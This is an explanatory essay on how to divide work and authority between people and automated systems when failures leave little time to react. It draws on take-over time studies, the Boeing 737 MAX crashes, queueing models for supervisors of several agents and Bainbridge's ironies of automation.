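# Supervisor or teammate: human roles with automated agents when there is little time to intervene

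## Supervisor, shared controller or teammate: the roles and the problem of time

Automated systems steer cars, fly aircraft, pick out targets for air-defence missiles and trade shares. AI agents, which carry out several steps toward a goal using tools such as code or accounts, now change files and run software for people. A person usually remains responsible for the result. Engineers and psychologists have described several ways to divide the work, and the authority over it, between that person and the machine. In supervisory control, the person supervises while the machine runs the task. In shared control, both work the same controls at once. In a teammate or peer design, each has its own part of the job, as members of a team do. Designers can also add automatic protection, a separate and usually simpler mechanism that stops or corrects the machine without waiting for a person. The choice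 matters most when a failure leaves very little time to react.

### Three seconds and five seconds

In a hypothetical port, an automated crane moves containers while an operator watches on a control-room screen with a stop button at hand. The crane's software treats a full container as an empty one, and as soon as the crane moves, the load begins to swing toward a parked truck. It will hit the truck three seconds after the swing becomes visible. The operator needs a second and a half to notice the swing, another second and a half to understand that it is not a normal correction, half a second to decide and half a second to press the button. The brakes then take one second to bring the load to rest. Stopping the load would therefore take five seconds, which is two seconds too long to prevent the collision.

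The operator in this story is competent, awake and entitled to stop the crane. None of that helps. Two quantities settle the outcome. The intervention window, W, runs from the first sign of the failure that somebody could notice to the last moment at which an action can still prevent the harm. The human response time, T_H, is the time the person needs to notice, understand, decide and act, plus the time the action needs to take effect. A person can prevent the harm only if T_H is no longer than W, and here five is longer than three. (The figures are only for illustration; real response times vary a great deal with the task.)

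So a designer who wants to save the truck has to lengthen W, shorten T_H, or keep the outcome from depending on anyone's reaction. The roles differ in which of these they make possible.

### Telling the roles apart

The roles differ in who acts, who can stop whom, and what the person is doing when the failure happens. The last of these is easy to overlook, although it determines a good part of T_H.

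| Role | Who acts | Who can stop whom | What the person is doing when the failure begins |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Supervisory control | The machine runs the task; the person sets goals | The person can stop the machine | Watching this machine, or another one |
| Shared control | Both, on the same task at the same moment | Each can push against the other; the design settles which is stronger | Already acting on the controls |
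| Teammate (peer) design | Each on its own part | Each can question the other; the person may have the last word | Working on their own part |
| Automatic protection | A separate mechanism, when something crosses a limit | The mechanism can stop the machine and, in some designs, the person | Anything at all |

"Who can stop whom" is a question about authority, meaning both the right and the technical power to decide which action goes ahead. Someone can have one without the other. The crane operator has the right to stop the load throughout but lacks the power to do so for those three seconds.

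### What a supervisor does

Much of the thinking about supervisory control goes back to Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Tsamados, Floridi and Taddeo (2024), in *Human control of AI systems*, quote his strictest definition, in which one or more people give a computer subgoals from time to time and receive information back, while the computer closes a continuous control loop. Closing a loop means repeatedly measuring with sensors, comparing the result with the goal and correcting with motors.

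An inner control loop runs continuously between the computer and the physical task, while an outer loop runs through the person, who occasionally sends a command and looks at the feedback. Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, puts one computer at the person's station and one or more at the task, typically with a gap in space and time between them. The gap may exist because the communication link is limited or because one station serves several machines in turn.

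This trade-off suits undersea work, because a robot arm on the seabed can correct its grip at once even if signals to the surface lag. It looks worse when the arm does something harmful, because the arm acts at the speed of the inner loop but the order to stop has to come through the outer one.

Sheridan breaks the supervisor's job into five functions, which an undersea arm that takes nuts off bolts can illustrate:

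1. **Plan.** Before anything moves, the operator works out the sequence: grip the nut, turn it, pull, check whether it has come free.
2. **Teach.** The operator enters the sequence as commands. One of them is a test: if the arm meets more than a certain force when it pulls, the nut is still on the bolt, and the arm must turn it again.
3. **Monitor.** The operator watches the run to see that it goes to plan and to detect failures.
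4. **Intervene.** The operator takes control back when the arm has reached its goal, or interrupts it in an emergency and gives it a new goal or procedure.
5. **Learn.** The operator draws on the experience to do better next time.

The number of functions varies between accounts. Sheridan's 1984 report has six because it separates monitoring from discovering that the machine has failed or finished. A short, undated essay by Sheridan in *Automation* also has six, but it makes diagnosing the problem a separate step between monitoring and intervening. The longer lists are more instructive than the short one for a fast failure, because a supervisor who is monitoring well must still discover the failure and diagnose it before intervening. In the crane example, those steps take up the whole three seconds.

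Planning, teaching and learning happen without time pressure. If the crane operator had set a lower speed limit near parked trucks that morning, the load might have taken eight seconds to reach the truck instead of three, and the same five-second response would have been quick enough. A supervisor's best chance against a fast failure may therefore come before the machine starts. Monitoring and intervening have a further weakness, because people who watch automation instead of doing the task lose awareness and skill. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made this weakness famous, and it is now called the out-of-the-loop problem.

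### Ten levels of automation

The best-known scale for the division of work comes from the same undersea research. Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, reviewed the remote control of underwater vehicles, with their arms and sensors, and distinguished ten levels. The last column below is an addition to their scale.

| Level | What the computer does | If the person does nothing |
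| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Carries out a job that the person has fully worked out and handed over | Nothing happens |
| 2 | Helps by determining the options | Nothing happens |
| 3 | Helps to determine the options and suggests one | Nothing happens |
| 4 | Selects an action, which the person may or may not carry out | Nothing happens |
| 5 | Selects an action and carries it out if the person approves | Nothing happens |
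| 6 | Selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it | The action goes ahead |
| 7 | Does the whole job, then tells the person what it did | The action goes ahead |
| 8 | Does the whole job and reports only if the person asks | The action goes ahead |
| 9 | Does the whole job and decides what to tell the person | The action goes ahead |
| 10 | Decides whether to do the job at all, does it, and decides whether to tell the person | The action goes ahead |

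At levels 2 to 4, the computer is an adviser. Sheridan observed in 1984 that the first such decision aids were built for medical diagnosis, geological prospecting and configuring computer systems, all tasks without time pressure. He noted that plans for aids to deal with nuclear power plants and gas-well blowouts were only then appearing.

At level 5, the machine waits for a person's approval before acting. At level 6, it announces an action and proceeds unless a person vetoes it in time. The person can prevent the action at either level, but an operator who fails to respond because they are distracted, confused or slow blocks it at level 5 and lets it through at level 6.

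An approval step would save the truck if the operator spots the mistake. The crane displays its intended move, including the weight it has assumed, and stays still until the operator approves. Whether the operator takes five seconds or fifty to see that the container is not empty, the only consequence is delay. This works because a crane at rest is safe. Waiting is dangerous in a car travelling toward a wall, which will crash if it holds off braking until someone approves. Approval also covers only what the machine proposes. If the operator approves a sound plan and a sensor fails halfway through the lift, W starts running and the earlier approval does not help.

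The usefulness of a veto step depends on the length of the notice. Suppose the crane shows the same plan but starts by itself after one second. If the operator could see the mistake in the plan, the window is now four seconds (one of notice and three of swinging), which is still too short. Two seconds of notice would bring it to five, just enough for an operator who is already looking at the right screen. Sheridan and Verplank's definition of level 6 covers this by requiring "plenty of time" to stop the action. When the notice is too short for the person to use, a system with a veto button and a countdown operates in practice at level 7, where the machine acts and the person is told what it did.

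Tsamados and colleagues cite Sheridan as calling the ten levels a rudimentary, qualitative idea, a way to think about machine behaviour and human roles. Designers and regulators have often treated them as a list of options to choose from. Canellas and Haga (2020) report that Sheridan explained in 2018 that the scale was never meant as "a prescription for designing automation". He gave the US road-safety regulator's categories for automated vehicles as a key example of levels that do not suit their context.

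There are good reasons for that modesty. Tsamados and colleagues point out that there is no proper guidance on how to apply the scale to a particular setting, and they cite other researchers' complaints that it lacks empirical validation and ignores moral responsibility. Jamieson and Skraaning, who draw on twenty years of realistic simulator studies of complex process control, go further and say that human-factors models have been of little use in predicting how people and automation perform. They based that judgement partly on a paper still in preparation, and industrial process control is only one kind of work, so it does not settle the matter for cars or aircraft. But it does give reason to doubt that choosing a level from a table will produce known results.

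A plainer defect of the scale for urgent failures is that it doesn't include time, apart from the phrase "plenty of time" at level 6. Two systems at the same level can leave the person a minute or half a second to intervene.

### In, on and out of the loop

A coarser set of three terms is now more common than the ten levels, especially in the debate about autonomous weapons. In the definitions for weapons that Tsamados and colleagues quote, a human is *in the loop* if the weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command. A human is *on the loop* if the weapon does both under the oversight of an operator who can override it. A human is *out of the loop* if the weapon does both without any human input or interaction.

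An approval step puts the person in the loop, while a veto step puts them on the loop, as does a stop button with no prior announcement, like the crane operator's. Because "on the loop" covers both a ten-minute countdown and a three-second swing, it helps to ask how much warning the person gets in any such system. Tsamados and colleagues similarly object that the three categories have spread widely without an operational framework that spells out what each involves in practice. In machine learning, "human in the loop" can also refer to people who give feedback to improve a model or review its outputs, and who may have no power over an action in progress.

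### Sharing control and trading it

A person and a machine share control when both work on the same task at the same time, as when a driver and a lane-keeping system both turn the steering wheel. The two trade control when only one has it at a time and passes it to the other. A driver who lets the car drive on the motorway and takes the wheel back at the exit has traded control twice.

When a machine shares control with a person, it can lighten the person's work or help the person do more than they normally could. When the two trade control, the machine replaces the person for a while. It can also stand by to take over if the person fails.

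Trading control requires a handover, which takes time. The moment a person resumes control is the take-over, and everything the person must do to get there counts toward T_H. Some of this work can be mechanical. In a master–slave arm, the distant arm copies the position of a hand-held one, but during automatic running it moves by itself, so at take-over the two no longer match and somebody has to realign them. The person's attention can also drift from the task and need to be brought back, though this is harder to see. Shared control avoids the handover because the person's hands are already on the controls, but the person and the machine may then push against each other.

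Supervisory control overlaps with traded control when a supervisor interrupts the machine and takes over steering by hand. A supervisor can also intervene without steering, by pressing a stop button or giving the machine a new goal.

### What "peer" implies

A peer in this sense has its own part of the task and can take the initiative by starting an action, asking a question or objecting to what its partner is doing. It also has to tell its partner what the partner needs to know. The words "peer" and "teammate" misleadingly suggest equality, because this role does not carry an equal right to the final decision. In an airline crew, for example, the first officer is expected to speak up, but the captain makes the final decision.

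Calling a product a "teammate" gives little indication of who can stop it. One of the definitions of teaming that Tsamados and colleagues collect requires two-way interaction and "the ability for the human to intervene at different levels in ongoing machine processes". They themselves reserve the term for teams in which the allocation of tasks adapts as the work goes on. They argue that teaming suits AI systems built on large general-purpose models better than supervision does, but concede that research on teaming has focused mostly on performance and much less on human control.

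Even when a human and a robot talk as peers, it still matters what the robot does if the human doesn't answer. Suppose a robot finds its path blocked and asks its human partner whether to go left or right. If the robot waits for an answer, the question is an approval step. If it carries on with its own plan, the same friendly question is close to a veto step.

### Several roles in one system

A designer can choose different human roles for different parts of a machine's work. The crane could travel along an empty quay under supervision, leaving the operator free to watch three other cranes. It could wait for approval before lifting a container whose weight looks wrong. The operator could share control through a lever for the last metre above a truck, and a sensor on the cable could cut the motor without anyone's approval whenever the swing passed a certain angle. Similarly, an AI agent on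 a company's computers could read files freely, announce a routine change a few minutes ahead, and wait for approval before deleting anything.

Designers should therefore usually define the human's role for each action rather than for the whole system, and they need to do so for every action whose harm could be complete before the person responds. Where roles conflict, they also have to decide in advance which prevails. For example, if the cable sensor cuts the motor while the operator is deliberately swinging the load clear of a person on the ground, there will be no time to work out whether the sensor or the operator should have priority.

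## How to work out whether a person can intervene in time

The crane example assumed that the operator always needed five seconds to respond and had three. On a real system both times vary, so a designer has to know what goes into a response time and how often it will exceed the time available.

### The five parts of a response

A car is driving itself along a motorway while its driver reads a message on a phone. A van has broken down in the lane ahead, which is more than the car's software can handle, so a chime asks the driver to take over. The driver has to notice the chime, look up and understand that the van is standing still, decide whether to brake or change lanes, then put down the phone and press the pedal. After that the brakes need time to slow the car. Together these five parts make up T_H, and the driver avoids the van only if T_H ≤ W. (Adding the parts up is a simplification,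 since they can overlap. A driver's hands may start toward the wheel before the eyes have found the van.)

Zhang, de Winter and colleagues (2019), in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, divide a take-over into much the same stages, but they separate getting the hands and feet back to the controls from the steering or braking itself. They did so because Zhang and others had found in an earlier experiment that moving the arms back to the driving position took longer than perceiving and processing the request.

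Researchers who time take-overs usually measure only until the driver first brakes or steers, so it is easy to forget the time the brakes need. Suppose the car is travelling at 120 km/h and would reach the van in six seconds at that speed. Hard braking on a dry road (8 m/s²) needs about 70 metres, which the car would otherwise cover in about two seconds. The driver must therefore be on the brakes within four seconds. An analyst must count those two seconds once, either by subtracting them from the window or by adding them to the response time.

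Splitting the response into steps also shows where time can be saved. If the crane operator had a standing instruction to press the button at any unexpected swing near a truck, they would no longer need the two seconds for understanding and deciding. The load would come to rest after three seconds, just when it would have hit the truck. That leaves no margin, and the operator would also stop the crane many times unnecessarily.

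### How often the person will be too late

Because T_H and W vary, the useful quantity is the probability of a miss, P(T_H > W).

Suppose an operator's response time has a median of 2.5 seconds and a lognormal distribution, meaning that the natural logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, here with a standard deviation of 0.5. About two-thirds of responses then take between 1.5 and 4.1 seconds, and a tail of slow responses pulls the mean up to about 2.8 seconds. These figures are illustrative, but the lopsided shape is realistic. Liang, Calvert and van Lint reviewed 100 articles in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (2026) and found that the distribution of drivers' take-over times typically has a long tail on the slow side.

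For this operator,

P(T_H > W) = 1 − Φ((ln W − ln 2.5) / 0.5)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. With a window of four seconds, the expression in brackets comes to 0.94, and about 17% of the curve lies above that point. The table gives the result for other windows and for two variants of the same operator.

| Window W | Median 2.5 s, log SD 0.5 | Faster: median 2.0 s, log SD 0.5 | More variable: median 2.5 s, log SD 0.8 |
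| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 s | 67% miss | 50% | 61% |
| 4 s | 17% | 8% | 28% |
| 6 s | 4% | 1% | 14% |
| 8 s | 1% | 0.3% | 7% |

About one response in six comes too late for a four-second window, even though the mean response time is more than a second shorter than the window. If the window were exactly as long as the mean, 40% of responses would be too late. A mean below the window therefore doesn't ensure that a person will respond in time. The median isn't enough by itself either, because the more variable operator has the same median as the first but misses an eight-second window seven times as often. The definition of the window also matters. If these are times to the first press of the brake, the four-second row applies to the driver with six seconds to the van, and the chance of a collision is 17% instead of 4%.

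Variation in the window makes a miss more likely. Suppose W has a median of six seconds and varies independently of the operator's response time, with the same spread on a log scale. The miss probability then rises from 4% to about 11%, because some slow responses coincide with short windows.

Some people do not respond at all, and this is more likely when they lose vigilance during a long, quiet watch. If an operator does not respond to 2% of failures, they will fail to intervene in time in about 6% of cases when the window is six seconds. A longer window cannot reduce that rate below 2%.

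If the chance of a miss is 4% per failure, the chance of at least one miss reaches one half after 17 failures. Whether that is tolerable depends on how harmful a miss is compared with the alternatives.

### What experiments on drivers have measured

Driving has by far the most data on take-overs. Zhang and colleagues pooled 129 studies of cars that steer and control their speed by themselves. Drivers were supposed to keep watching the road in some studies and were free to do something else in others. The studies yielded 520 average take-over times from 4,556 participants. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

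Much of this range comes from what the experimenters asked people to do, so a time from one experiment is not a general human response time. In one experiment the review describes, participants had to brake as soon as a red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. At the other extreme, drivers who saw a 60-second countdown took nearly 20 seconds.

To separate the causes, Zhang and colleagues compared conditions within the same study, so that other things stayed equal.

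| Comparison within the same study | Average change in mean take-over time | Five or fewer studies? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Long time budget instead of a short one | +1.35 s | No |
| Handheld device in use | +1.33 s | No |
| Eyes closed beforehand instead of alert | +1.19 s | Yes |
| Other traffic around | +0.49 s | Yes |
| Hands-free visual task, such as watching a film | +0.29 s | No |
| Take-over request instead of none | −0.58 s | No |
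| Second take-over instead of the first | −1.00 s | No |
| Warning by sound or vibration instead of a visual one only | −1.41 s | Yes |

The time budget in the first row runs from the request, or from the critical event if there is no request, to the collision or the limit of what the automation can handle. Across all the studies, drivers took an average of 2.25 seconds to take over when urgency was high and 3.95 seconds when it was low. Zhang and colleagues attribute the difference to motivation as well as ability, since drivers who have time check the mirrors and adjust their seat before they take the wheel.

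T_H depends partly on W, so a designer cannot measure response times with one window and assume they will hold for another. A longer window still helps, because drivers use only part of the extra time. In an experiment by Wu and colleagues (2024), listed by Liang and colleagues, drivers with budgets of 3, 7, 11 and 15 seconds took over after an average of 2.07, 2.98, 3.47 and 3.08 seconds. Increasing the budget from three seconds to seven lengthened the response by less than one second, so drivers had about three more seconds to spare.

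The spread of take-over times matters as much as the mean. In the pooled data, the mean and standard deviation had a correlation of 0.82 across 397 conditions, so conditions that slow the average driver usually also lengthen the tail of slow responses. In the examples that Liang and colleagues tabulate, the standard deviation is between about a quarter and three-fifths of the mean. For the operator with the median of 2.5 seconds, the standard deviation is a little over half the mean, which is toward the high end of that range.

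There are good reasons not to infer crash risk directly from these averages. Zhang and colleagues caution that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep, which averages barely reflect. Studies also left out participants who never reacted, which makes take-overs look faster than they were. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people went through several conditions, and people get faster with practice. Only five studies used a real car, which could instead make the averages too slow. From 1,143 take-overs that four vehicle manufacturers had recorded, Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds, less than half the pooled figure.

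A fast response may also be a bad one. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments in which drivers under high mental workload or with little time reacted quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard. A later meta-analysis of 51 studies linked shorter take-over times to harder acceleration, less steady lane-keeping and somewhat more crashes. It also linked traffic to shorter take-over times, whereas the 2019 results linked it to longer ones, so the effect of traffic is still unsettled. But both sources indicate that quick responses can be poor ones, so P(T_H > W) is a lower bound on the probability of failure. It counts people who act too late but not those who act in time and do the wrong thing.

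How long should the budget be, then? Seven seconds is a common choice in experiments with distracted drivers. Liang and colleagues doubt that it is enough, partly because earlier researchers had found that drivers with seven seconds still had a poor grasp of the situation around them. The budgets that experimenters recommended after their tests ranged from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues propose to set the budget for each occasion:

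time budget = predicted take-over time + buffer

The buffer covers errors in the prediction and leaves time to carry out the manoeuvre. Averaged over the studies, the take-over time is 2.65 seconds and the buffer is 6.00 seconds. In one cited experiment, which compared buffers of three to six seconds, four seconds was the shortest that kept collisions below the rate the researchers had set in advance.

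They think a request can also come too early, because drivers may take it for a false alarm and ignore it. They therefore expect outcomes to improve as the time budget grows past the take-over time and then to get worse again, though they give no numbers. The proposal also needs a car that can predict how long its particular driver will take. If the buffer is derived from averages, a designer can't tell how many slow drivers it protects without seeing the whole distribution of take-over times. Zhang and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish the time of every take-over.

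Sensors that detect hazards further ahead would help every driver, including those who are slow to respond. The 2019 meta-analysis recommends these sensors, or radio links between vehicles, over new kinds of warning, which it predicts would bring only small gains.

### The response that Boeing assumed

Two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which killed 346 people, show how dangerous a wrong assumption about pilots' responses can be. When a sensor indicated that the nose was too high relative to the airflow, software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System) pushed the nose down by moving the stabilizer, the small horizontal wing at the tail. In the original version, one faulty sensor could trigger it. Pilots could counter the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS started again five seconds later. To stop it for good, they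 had to flip two cutout switches.

Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. According to *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the company assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls and follow the procedure they had memorised for a runaway stabilizer. It therefore rated the hazard "major", two steps below "catastrophic". These assumptions were in line with guidance from the US regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA).

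Boeing also had pilots try the failure in a simulator. Its engineers made the stabilizer move as MCAS would move it, but did not simulate the faulty sensor that would trigger the movement. The test pilots therefore felt the nose drop and saw the trim wheel turn without any other distractions.

The crews of the two flights had much more to sort out. On Lion Air flight 610, in October 2018, the captain's control column began to shake during take-off, warning of an impending stall, and the instruments on the two sides showed different speeds and altitudes. MCAS then pushed the nose down for ten seconds. The crew countered it, and five seconds later it began again. After a pause while the flaps were out, MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times in six minutes, and the crew did not fully counter the last few.

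The crew of Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 had similar warnings in March 2019. They discussed the cutout switches after MCAS pushed the nose down a second time, and the flight data are consistent with their using them. But the aircraft was still trimmed nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls. The data indicate that the switches were no longer in the cutout position about half a minute before impact. MCAS then pushed the nose down once more, and the aircraft dived.

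A single reaction time would not show what went wrong in these crashes. The Lion Air pilots acted quickly and repeatedly, but they did not fully understand the problem, and nothing in the cockpit indicated which of the many warnings to deal with first. The Ethiopian crew used the right switches, but this did not have the effect they needed. Another crew had flown the Lion Air aircraft on its previous flight with the same fault. After several nose-down pushes, the captain used the cutout switches, put them back, saw the problem return and cut the power again, and the crew landed safely. Because two crews had different outcomes with the same fault in the same aircraft, a probability describes the situation better than a fixed response.

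The NTSB worked from preliminary accident reports, and it mentions training and the pilots' earlier experience as other possible influences. Its objection to the method doesn't depend on those details, because Boeing had tested how pilots respond to a moving stabilizer without the other alarms that the same fault sets off. In *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019), the Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel of aviation authorities, similarly found that nobody had marked MCAS for extra scrutiny of its human factors, so nobody designed test cases for them.

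The General Aviation Manufacturers Association's *Boeing 737 MAX Related Reports & Recommendations* (2023) summarises the same panel's findings on where assumed response times come from. FAA guidance tells test pilots to wait before they respond to a failure, allowing one second for recognition and then one to three seconds for reaction. Manufacturers seemed to have turned this into a design assumption that any pilot will respond correctly within four seconds. Unlike a test pilot, an airline pilot on a routine flight doesn't know which failure is coming or what to do about it. The panel identified no studies that supported the figures, and it cited FAA experiments in which private pilots took many seconds, sometimes minutes, to recognise and respond to a malfunction.

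Boeing had an internal warning of this kind. In one simulator session, the reaction to a mistaken MCAS activation took more than ten seconds, according to Aviation Week's *Boeing Aware Of Pilot-Response Issues During MAX Certification, Report Finds*. Certain failures count as catastrophic if pilots take at least ten seconds to counter them, and the manufacturer must then build in specific safeguards. The House Transportation Committee (2020) accused Boeing of withholding its knowledge that pilots had ten seconds or less to respond.

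AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) reports that, after the first crash, the FAA concluded that 99 out of 100 crews could follow its new instructions and react within ten seconds. The agency also projected as many as 15 more fatal accidents over the life of the model if nobody fixed the fault. A response that fails 1% of the time is a poor safeguard for a worldwide fleet in which the same sensor can fail many times. The 99% figure was also an assumption about how people would respond to what Representative Peter DeFazio called a "cacophony" of alarms.

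The NTSB asked the FAA to develop proper methods for testing such assumptions. Congress went further with a law, quoted by GAMA, that bars the FAA from certifying a new airliner unless the manufacturer has used realistic pilot response times, based on test data or other technical validation. The ban applies once the FAA has issued the necessary regulations.

### When one supervisor has several agents

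If a person supervises several agents instead of one, an agent may need help while the person is busy with another. T_H then also includes the time the agent spends waiting for help.

Suppose each agent asks for help four times an hour, at random moments, and the supervisor needs one minute per request on average, sometimes much less and sometimes much more. The standard model for this is a single-server queue, like a shop with one till. If λ is the number of requests per hour and μ is the number the supervisor could handle per hour, here 60, then

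average wait = λ / (μ(μ − λ))

Ten agents make 40 requests an hour, and each request waits 2 minutes on average before the supervisor turns to it. With fourteen agents, there are 56 requests an hour and the average wait is 14 minutes, seven times as long. With fifteen agents, requests come in as fast as the supervisor can deal with them, and the queue grows without limit.

Managers who look only at workload may overestimate a supervisor's spare capacity, because requests can queue even when the supervisor is mostly idle. With five agents, the supervisor is idle two-thirds of the time, but one request in three arrives while the supervisor is dealing with another. That is already serious if a failure unfolds quickly. With ten agents and a window of six seconds, about 64% of requests are still waiting for the supervisor to look at them when the window closes. The operator in the earlier example,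 with a single machine, missed 4%.

The model is rough. If every request took exactly one minute, the average waits would halve, to 1 and 7 minutes. Agents that stop while they wait send no new requests, which also shortens the queue. But failures often come in clusters: a faulty update or a network outage can make all ten agents request help at once, and the tenth then waits about nine minutes, even on a quiet day. Putting urgent requests first helps only if the supervisor can drop the current case immediately and the agent can identify its request as urgent.

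The effect of a long queue depends on what the agents do while a request is waiting. If they wait safely for approval, they lose 14 minutes of work, and the supervisor may be tempted to approve requests without looking. If they carry on unless someone stops them, most of their actions will be over before the supervisor reads the request.

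## Supervisory control: monitoring, taking over, and why both fail under time pressure

A supervisor who watches only one machine has no queue of requests, but may still respond too late because people lose awareness and skill when they only watch, which is known as the out-of-the-loop problem.

### One failure from beginning to end

On a hypothetical night shift at a chemical plant, a computer keeps a reactor at a steady temperature by adjusting the flow of cooling water. A pump starts to lose power, and the computer opens a valve wider to compensate, so the temperature stays steady. After forty minutes the valve is fully open and the temperature begins to climb. The operator now has five minutes to prevent a runaway reaction.

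Bainbridge drew on vigilance studies to argue that even highly motivated people cannot effectively watch a screen on which nothing happens for more than about half an hour. Some plants made operators keep a log to force them to pay attention, but she pointed out that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

An alert operator might also have missed this fault, because the computer's corrections masked it. Bainbridge described how automatic control can camouflage a failure by compensating for it until the trend is beyond control. The intervention window opened at two o'clock, when the valve began to move, and lasted 45 minutes. An operator who looked only at the temperature would have had just the last five minutes to intervene. An alarm on the valve's position would give the operator most of the other 40 as well.

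Next the operator has to work out what is wrong. Somebody who had been running the reactor by hand would already know that it had needed more and more water since two o'clock. Bainbridge observed that this kind of knowledge consists more of predictions and decisions than of raw readings, and that it takes time to build up. Operators of manually controlled plants would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who must act at once has very little information to go on.

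People also need time to take over, even when the controls are within reach. *Impact of Partially Automated Driving Functions on Forensic Accident Reconstruction* describes a simulator study with 32 drivers, whose car could not steer sharply enough for a bend. None of them stayed in their lane. They first had to get their hands to the wheel, and their steering reactions took between 1.18 and 1.74 seconds. In a second test, the car braked for no reason, and 25 drivers failed to override it with the accelerator, although half of the group had received the kind of information found in a car manual.

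The last step is to bring the process back under control. Bainbridge cited studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while beginners made it swing around the target. Physical skill fades without use, so a former expert who has spent years monitoring may perform like a beginner. Unsteady control also makes diagnosis harder, because the operator can't easily tell whether a swing in temperature comes from the faulty pump or from their own last correction. Drivers have a similar difficulty. *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* describes an earlier experiment in which drivers who took over from automatic steering to avoid an obstacle were less stable than drivers who had been steering all along.

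### Bainbridge's ironies

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote mainly about industrial plants. She argued that designers often automate because they consider the operator unreliable, then leave the operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. Those tasks include dealing with abnormal conditions, which call for unusual actions. The operator then needs more skill than average and a lighter workload, but automation has taken away the practice and the emergency adds to the workload.

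Her second irony is that a company installs an automatic controller because it does the job better than a person, then asks a person to monitor whether it is doing the job properly. If the computer processes more variables than a person can, and does so faster, the supervisor can't follow its decisions as it makes them and can at most judge whether the results look acceptable. If the company bought the computer because human judgement wasn't good enough for the task, it is unclear why the supervisor's judgement should override the computer's decision.

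The better the automation works, the less practice the supervisor gets. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful systems, which rarely need a person, may need the greatest investment in training. She also reported a concern that many supervisors of her day, who had run their plants by hand, were relying on skills that the next generation would never acquire.

Better automation can reduce accidents even if it leaves the supervisor out of practice. Suppose a system fails 100 times a year and its well-practised supervisor misses 10% of the failures, which leads to ten accidents. An improved version fails only ten times a year, but its out-of-practice supervisor misses half of the failures, which leads to five accidents. Accidents become more frequent only if the chance of a miss rises by a larger factor than the number of failures falls. The danger is that designers will expect too few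 accidents. A designer who assumed that the supervisor would still miss only 10% would have expected one accident a year instead of five.

Bainbridge limited what a supervisor should have to do. She thought a system should shut down automatically when doing so is simple and cheap. Manual shutdown is workable if the process can be left for several minutes while the operator works out what is happening. For failures that develop within a few seconds and without warning, she considered a reliable automatic response necessary, whatever it costs. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process.

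### Losing awareness while the machine decides

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested the out-of-the-loop problem by having people solve navigation problems with an expert system, a program that applies rules taken from human experts. They compared five levels of control: the person made every decision, the program offered recommendations, the program proposed a decision for approval, the program decided unless the person vetoed it, or the program made every decision. Then the program failed and people had to decide alone.

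In Endsley and Kiris's study, people took longer to decide after the automation failed if they had lost situation awareness, which means knowing what is going on, what it means and what is likely to happen next. The loss was greatest under full automation and smaller when people kept some part in the decisions. Endsley and Kiris attributed it to the change from actively processing information to passively receiving it. The task was choosing a route, which is calm work, and decisions became slower but not worse, but when there is little time to intervene, a slow decision can be enough to cause an accident.

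The effect of automation also depends on which part of the work the machine takes over. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reported that people doing a simulated control task gained most when the computer carried out the actions, but those who had given up that role recovered worse when the computer failed. A later meta-analysis of 18 studies by Onnasch and others found the same trade-off more generally, with more automation improving routine performance but reducing operators' awareness and their ability to recover from a failure.

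### Drivers who watched and still crashed

Engineers at Volvo Cars used a test track to study whether making supervisors pay attention keeps them from failing. *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor, Tivesten and colleagues, 2018) reports three experiments with 106 drivers, all Volvo employees who did not work on automated driving. Their car followed another one at up to 70 km/h for half an hour, steering and keeping its distance almost without fault. Then the car in front swerved, revealing either a full garbage bag or a stationary balloon car in the lane.

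*Driver conflict response during supervised automation* (Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues, 2021), which analysed videos of two of the experiments, puts that moment at about three seconds, or 60 metres, before impact. Drivers could also have glimpsed the object about eight seconds earlier, as they came over a crest.

In the first experiment, the engineers told 30 drivers to supervise but gave them no reminders, and the car braked for the obstacle by itself. More than a third of the drivers looked away from the road for over eight seconds at a time. The longest glance away lasted almost 40 seconds, and one driver was asleep when the obstacle appeared.

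For the other 76 drivers, the car did not brake. They received warnings whenever they looked away too long. Before the drive, 60 of them had half an hour of training, in which they were told that the car would not detect certain obstacles and that they would have to brake or steer. Half of those 60 also had to keep their hands on the wheel. The warnings improved attention. Between 15 and 10 seconds before reaching the object, drivers had their eyes on the road 93% of the time, compared with 76% in the first experiment. Even so, 21 of the 76 (28%) hit the object.

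| Preparation and reminders | Drivers who hit the object |
| --- | --- |
| Written instructions, reminders to look ahead | 5 of 16 |
| Training, reminders to look ahead | 7 of 30 |
| Training, reminders to look ahead and hold the wheel | 9 of 30 |

Of the drivers who crashed, 95% said afterwards that they had expected the car to act. Pipkorn and colleagues report that these drivers generally reacted later than the others at every stage, from the first sign of surprise to steering and braking, and that some never touched the wheel. All five drivers who hit the bag in the second experiment watched the road for the whole of the last five seconds. They saw the obstacle but did not realise in time that they had to avoid it themselves. Victor and colleagues compare this to two badminton players who each leave the shuttlecock to the other.

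Understanding the situation, and in particular who would act, used up the time available to intervene. Unlike a driver steering by hand, a supervisor has to work out whether the car will brake. The most natural way to find out is to wait and see, which takes up the time needed for braking.

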